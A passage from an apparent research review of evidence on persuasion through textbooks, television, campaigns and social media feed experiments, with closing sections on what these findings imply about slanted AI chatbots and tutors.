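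| What the survey measured | Shift | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials and institutions | +0.25 SD | Yes |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | +0.16 SD | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 SD | Yes |
| Doubt about unconstrained democracy | +0.16 SD | Borderline |
| Doubt about free markets | +0.19 SD | Yes |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 SD | No |
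| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | +0.07 SD | No |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 SD | No |
| Political activity | +0.08 SD | No |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | +0.21 SD | Yes |

The effect on trust was about seven times the effect of stealth persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues. It was smaller than the immediate effect of a single overt conversation in that trial, but these students had left school about one to four years earlier. The effects were similar across year groups, which suggests they did not fade quickly. Trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so the books seem to have affected views of the government specifically.

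Cantoni and colleagues estimated a persuasion rate of 38% for trust in the central government and 47% for trust in local government. The median across all questions was 8%.

*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) reanalysed these data with a method designed for staggered introductions and generally found higher rates of persuasion. It estimates that among the first students to use the new books in provinces that switched in 2007, 64% would have expressed high trust in the central government anyway, 15% did so because of the books, and 21% did not. The books therefore persuaded about 43% of the students who would not otherwise have expressed high trust. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 75%.

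How often the new books mentioned a topic does not fully explain which views changed. The books said little about the environment, so the lack of an effect there is unsurprising. But they used the term for the Chinese nation as a single ethnic group 100 times, compared with once in the old books, and students' sense of identity barely changed. Views about officials and how to run an economy may have been easier to change because most teenagers have little first-hand experience of either, but have had a sense of who they are since childhood. The survey did not measure basic values such as security or achievement, but the results for identity suggest that these might have been harder to change than opinions of institutions.

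The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have invested in stocks, which fits their greater doubts about markets. But they were not significantly more active in politics than other students, and they did not cooperate more with ethnic minorities. Peking University students had few chances to act on their political views, and some had been too young to vote in Beijing's most recent local election.

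The evidence suggests that students were not simply repeating what they had learned for the exam. The questions did not resemble exam questions, and the answers covered the whole scale. Science students, whose university places depended much less on the politics exam, showed similar effects on most measures, though not on views of markets.

One weakness is that only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. When the researchers later surveyed 347 students who had not responded, the results for trust and markets were similar, but those for doubts about democracy and for political activity were quite different. The statistical evidence is also weaker after allowing for similarities among students from the same province, which raises the p-value for the effect on trust from 0.006 to 0.062.

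The effect on other pupils could be smaller, because Peking University's students had learned their textbooks unusually well, or larger, because these students have a reputation for being critical of the government.

### Heavy viewers and their picture of the world

Cultivation researchers study whether years of watching television make people see the world as television shows it. For example, crime is much more common on television than in most viewers' lives, so heavy viewers might overestimate their risk of becoming a victim. Cultivation theory concerns patterns that many programmes share, which makes it close to the idea of value drift.

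Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan combined five decades of these studies in *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021) and found an average correlation of about 0.11 between how much television people watched and how strongly they held television-like views. If television caused all of this correlation, someone who watched one standard deviation more than average would hold such views about 0.11 standard deviations more strongly.

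However, the studies mostly compare heavy and light viewers at one point in time. People who are afraid of crime may stay at home and watch more television, and illness, poverty or unemployment could increase both fear and viewing. The Brazilian and Italian studies are much better evidence that entertainment has lasting effects, because where people lived determined when they could start watching.

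### Campaigns that barely persuade

Political campaigns provide strong evidence on the other side. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments from American elections. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact long before election day sometimes changed people's minds at first, but the effect faded before they voted.

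Commercial advertising is not reliably persuasive either. The brewer Anheuser-Busch ran experiments in the 1960s in which sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so it cut its advertising in most markets. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also describe an online experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo! users. Those assigned to see a retailer's advertisements spent 3% more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

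Small average effects probably mean that most individuals barely changed. Large shifts in opposite directions could also average out to nearly zero, if a message attracted some people and repelled others, but Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, finds that people respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount.

These results are compatible with the larger effects of textbooks and television. A campaign leaflet takes a minute to read, openly supports one side and may arrive on the same day as a leaflet from the other. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. The Chinese pupils, by contrast, studied one account for three years and had to learn it for an exam. Even Fox News, which broadcast for hours every day, moved the vote by less than a percentage point in its first four years.

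### What carries over to conversational AI

The textbook reform is the closest parallel to AI tutors, because a ministry can give both to every pupil in a year group and both carry the authority of the school. But the textbooks delivered a deliberate message, and pupils' university places depended on remembering it. A tutor with an unintended slant would probably have a weaker effect, since its emphasis would vary between answers and pupils would not have to memorise it.

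The soap operas show that a source can change how people live without arguing for anything. A companion that always described a certain kind of family or career as normal might have a similar effect. However, tens of millions of Brazilians watched the same episodes and could talk about them the next day, and Paluck's participants listened to the radio drama in groups. A private conversation with a chatbot is weaker evidence of what the neighbours accept. A chatbot can still influence a user's idea of what is normal by answering questions about what most people think or do.

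Viewers can leave Fox News for a channel with a different slant, but switching chatbots offers less protection if most of them lean the same way, as the audits suggest they do on many questions. Unlike television, chatbots can also answer a user's objections, which may be one reason a single overt conversation has such a high persuasion rate.

The biggest difference may be who chooses the subject. Television editors decide what viewers hear about, and social media ranking systems have a similar role, but chatbot users mostly raise the subjects themselves, which limits their exposure to a slant on any one issue. Suppose, purely for illustration, that slanted conversation moved people as much per hour as cable news does in Martin and Yurukoglu's model, and each conversation lasted five minutes. Someone who had three conversations a day, and talked about politics as often as Claude's American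 users did in October, would spend about six minutes a week on politics. In a year, they would move about 0.5% of the way towards the assistant's position.

If a general outlook affected every answer, the same person would be exposed to it for an hour and three-quarters a week. They would move about 9% of the way toward it in a year, not counting any influence from friends and relatives that pulled them back.

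## Field experiments on social media feeds

Social media feeds are the closest precedent for chatbots that adapt to the person using them. Unlike a television broadcast, a feed differs from user to user, and the company that runs it can change it for millions of people overnight. Early feeds listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most platforms now use an algorithm that chooses and orders posts by predicting which ones the user will click on, like or share. Researchers can measure the algorithm's political effects by changing the feed for a random group of users and leaving it unchanged for the rest.

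### Three months without the usual feed

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run field experiments on Facebook and Instagram. A team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan replaced consenting users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that this substantially changed what people saw. On Facebook, political content rose by 15% and uncivil posts fell by 43%. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, though only from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. People also spent roughly a fifth less time on the platform. But their political knowledge, their positions on issues and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

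A second experiment tested the fear that people hear only from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers moved posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own politics further down the feed. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 54% of the feed to 36%, or from 143 a day to 92. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and posts from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%.

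None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. One likely reason is that politics made up only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw. People were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

These experiments have some weaknesses. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so researchers were partly comparing the chronological feed with an unusually strict version of the algorithm. Participants' friends also kept their algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the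 Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes the project's independent observer, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda "in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### Leaving the platform altogether

Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) summarises two early trials with opposite results. Americans who gave up Facebook for a month around the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who gave it up during the week of Srebrenica genocide commemorations became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The researchers there suspected that people without Facebook talked mostly to members of their own group, while those who stayed on it saw expressions of regret. If so, the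 effect of leaving Facebook depended on what replaced it.

Larger trials found smaller effects on polarisation. In 2020, researchers on the Meta project recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. Iyer reports that polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD on each platform, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. During the 2022 French presidential election, Arceneaux and colleagues offered half of 2,246 Facebook users €80 to deactivate their accounts for several weeks and found almost no effect on polarisation.

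In a combined estimate from the four trials, deactivating Facebook has no effect on polarisation, lowers political knowledge by 0.09 SD and raises well-being by 0.05 SD. But these are the effects of a short break. Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years, and many will have expected to go back.

### Switching the algorithm on

Researchers can learn more about how an algorithm changes people by introducing it to users who haven't been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two without X's cooperation. They paid the users to stay on that feed for about seven weeks and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

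About three-quarters of these people had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the random assignment produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and the rest kept the chronological one. Among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed, about half switched to the chronological one. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations. For the political measures other than the last, a positive number means a conservative shift.

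| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

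Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved opinion on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any political measure, and the sample was large enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

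Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may change within weeks, while political identities take much longer. The experiment did not measure basic values, which would probably change even more slowly.

The effect was more than three times that of eight weeks of stealth persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues. Differences in exposure could explain much of the gap, since about half of the posts in these users' feeds were political, while the assistant in that trial seldom mentioned basic income.

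The effect on the whole country would be much smaller. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) includes an estimate that 21% of American adults use X. If the algorithm had moved all of them by 0.12 SD, the national average would have shifted by about 0.025 SD, enough to move about 1 person in 100 across the midpoint. This figure is probably too high, because occasional users see less of the feed.

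### Why switching it off moved nothing back

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, while liberal ones rose only from 32% to 33%.

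Liberal posts were therefore still nearly twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, perhaps because 46% of the participants were Democrats. Opinion moved towards the side whose share of posts had grown, even though the other side still had more posts. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for the shift, with Democrats' views hardly changing, but the sample was too small to be sure.

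Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of a reversal to the accounts people followed. If the algorithm shows a man a post by a conservative activist and he follows her, her posts will still appear when he returns to the chronological feed, because that feed shows everyone he follows. Solomon Messing of New York University had similarly warned in a letter to *Science* that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups might polarise the networks that users build.

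The data from X fit this explanation. Among people who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switchers' chronological feeds would also have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who had long used the algorithm and then switched it off kept following much the same accounts as before.

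But new follows can't easily explain all of the original shift. If the extra 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account had produced all of it, each would have had to move by more than 3 SD. Most of the immediate change probably came from the posts the algorithm showed, or from people who already followed conservative accounts and added more. New follows better explain why a change might last, but the evidence for this is indirect, since the researchers did not later switch the algorithm off for the people who had just started using it.

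The two groups may also have reacted differently because they contained different kinds of people. The algorithm was the default on X, so anyone using the chronological feed had chosen it. This small group was the most informative about the algorithm's first effects, but its members were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

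Nyhan and colleagues had already warned that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it. They chose to remove it partly for ethical reasons. They found that their results did not depend on how long someone had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against the idea that years of accumulated connections hid an effect, though few users were new to Facebook by 2020.

The algorithm's slant may not have been deliberate. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, attributes the shift to a system that promotes whatever holds attention, which in that setting was more conservative content. The same design might push opinion to the left in another country or year. X's algorithm may also have changed since 2023.

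### Moving hostile posts up or down

Removing content can have an effect if researchers choose the right content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of X users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average feed.

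After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent a week either pushing these posts far down the feed or adding more of them. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with an unaltered feed. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own comparison group. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

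The extension removed hostile posts even from accounts the user followed, whereas a chronological feed would have kept them. That may be why removing posts had an effect here. Removing hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding them, even though the first group saw 91% fewer and the second saw only 23% more, so each added post may have had a larger effect than each removed one. However, the added posts came from other participants' feeds and may have differed in other ways.

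Longer exposure has not produced a larger effect so far. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months with 9,386 people. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, and reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.03 SD. If the effects had built up steadily, six months should have achieved far more than one week. But the browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, and the rankings differed from the one Piccardi and colleagues used.

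Companies can also make feeds less hostile without judging individual posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes an experiment that gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Ranking posts by engagement made moralised and hostile political content more visible. According to Northwestern University (2026), a redesigned feed that gave less weight to the accounts engagement ranking usually favours reduced this amplification without spoiling people's overall experience.

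### What a chatbot might leave behind

An experiment that takes a feed away from established users measures only the effect the feed is still having. It misses earlier effects, such as opinions that have already changed and sources that users have already adopted. The null results from Facebook are therefore good evidence that a few months of a different feed would not have undone polarisation in 2020, but poor evidence that the feed had never contributed to it.

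The same problem would affect a study that paid people to stop using ChatGPT for six weeks. The trial by Velez and colleagues avoids part of it because it added a slant rather than removing one, so this asymmetry can't explain its small result. But everyone in the trial used an assistant with whatever lean its underlying model already had, and some had used another assistant before. The trial could not show how that lean had affected them when they started using one.

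Chatbots have no list of followed accounts. The closest equivalent may be the sources a chatbot introduces, though this is an inference that no experiment has tested. A woman who asks about school policy might subscribe to a newsletter the chatbot cites and keep reading it after she stops using the chatbot. Changes in her habits could also last. If she stopped checking a newspaper or asking her brother's opinion while she used the chatbot, she may not start again after she quits.

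An assistant's memory of a user stays with the company, so it would stop affecting someone who left but could preserve an old bias for someone who stayed. If an assistant had spent a year steering a user's questions about work towards pay and promotion, and had stored a note that he cares most about his career, that note could still bias its answers after the developer corrected the model.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an assistant to a random half of a group of people who had never used one, withdrawing it from some of them after several months, and continuing to survey everyone. This would show the effect of starting and how much of it remained after stopping. Suitable participants would be hard to find, since adults who still avoid chatbots may be as unusual as the people who chose X's chronological feed. Pupils whose schools introduce an AI tutor at different times would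 be a better group, provided researchers surveyed them before their first lesson with it.
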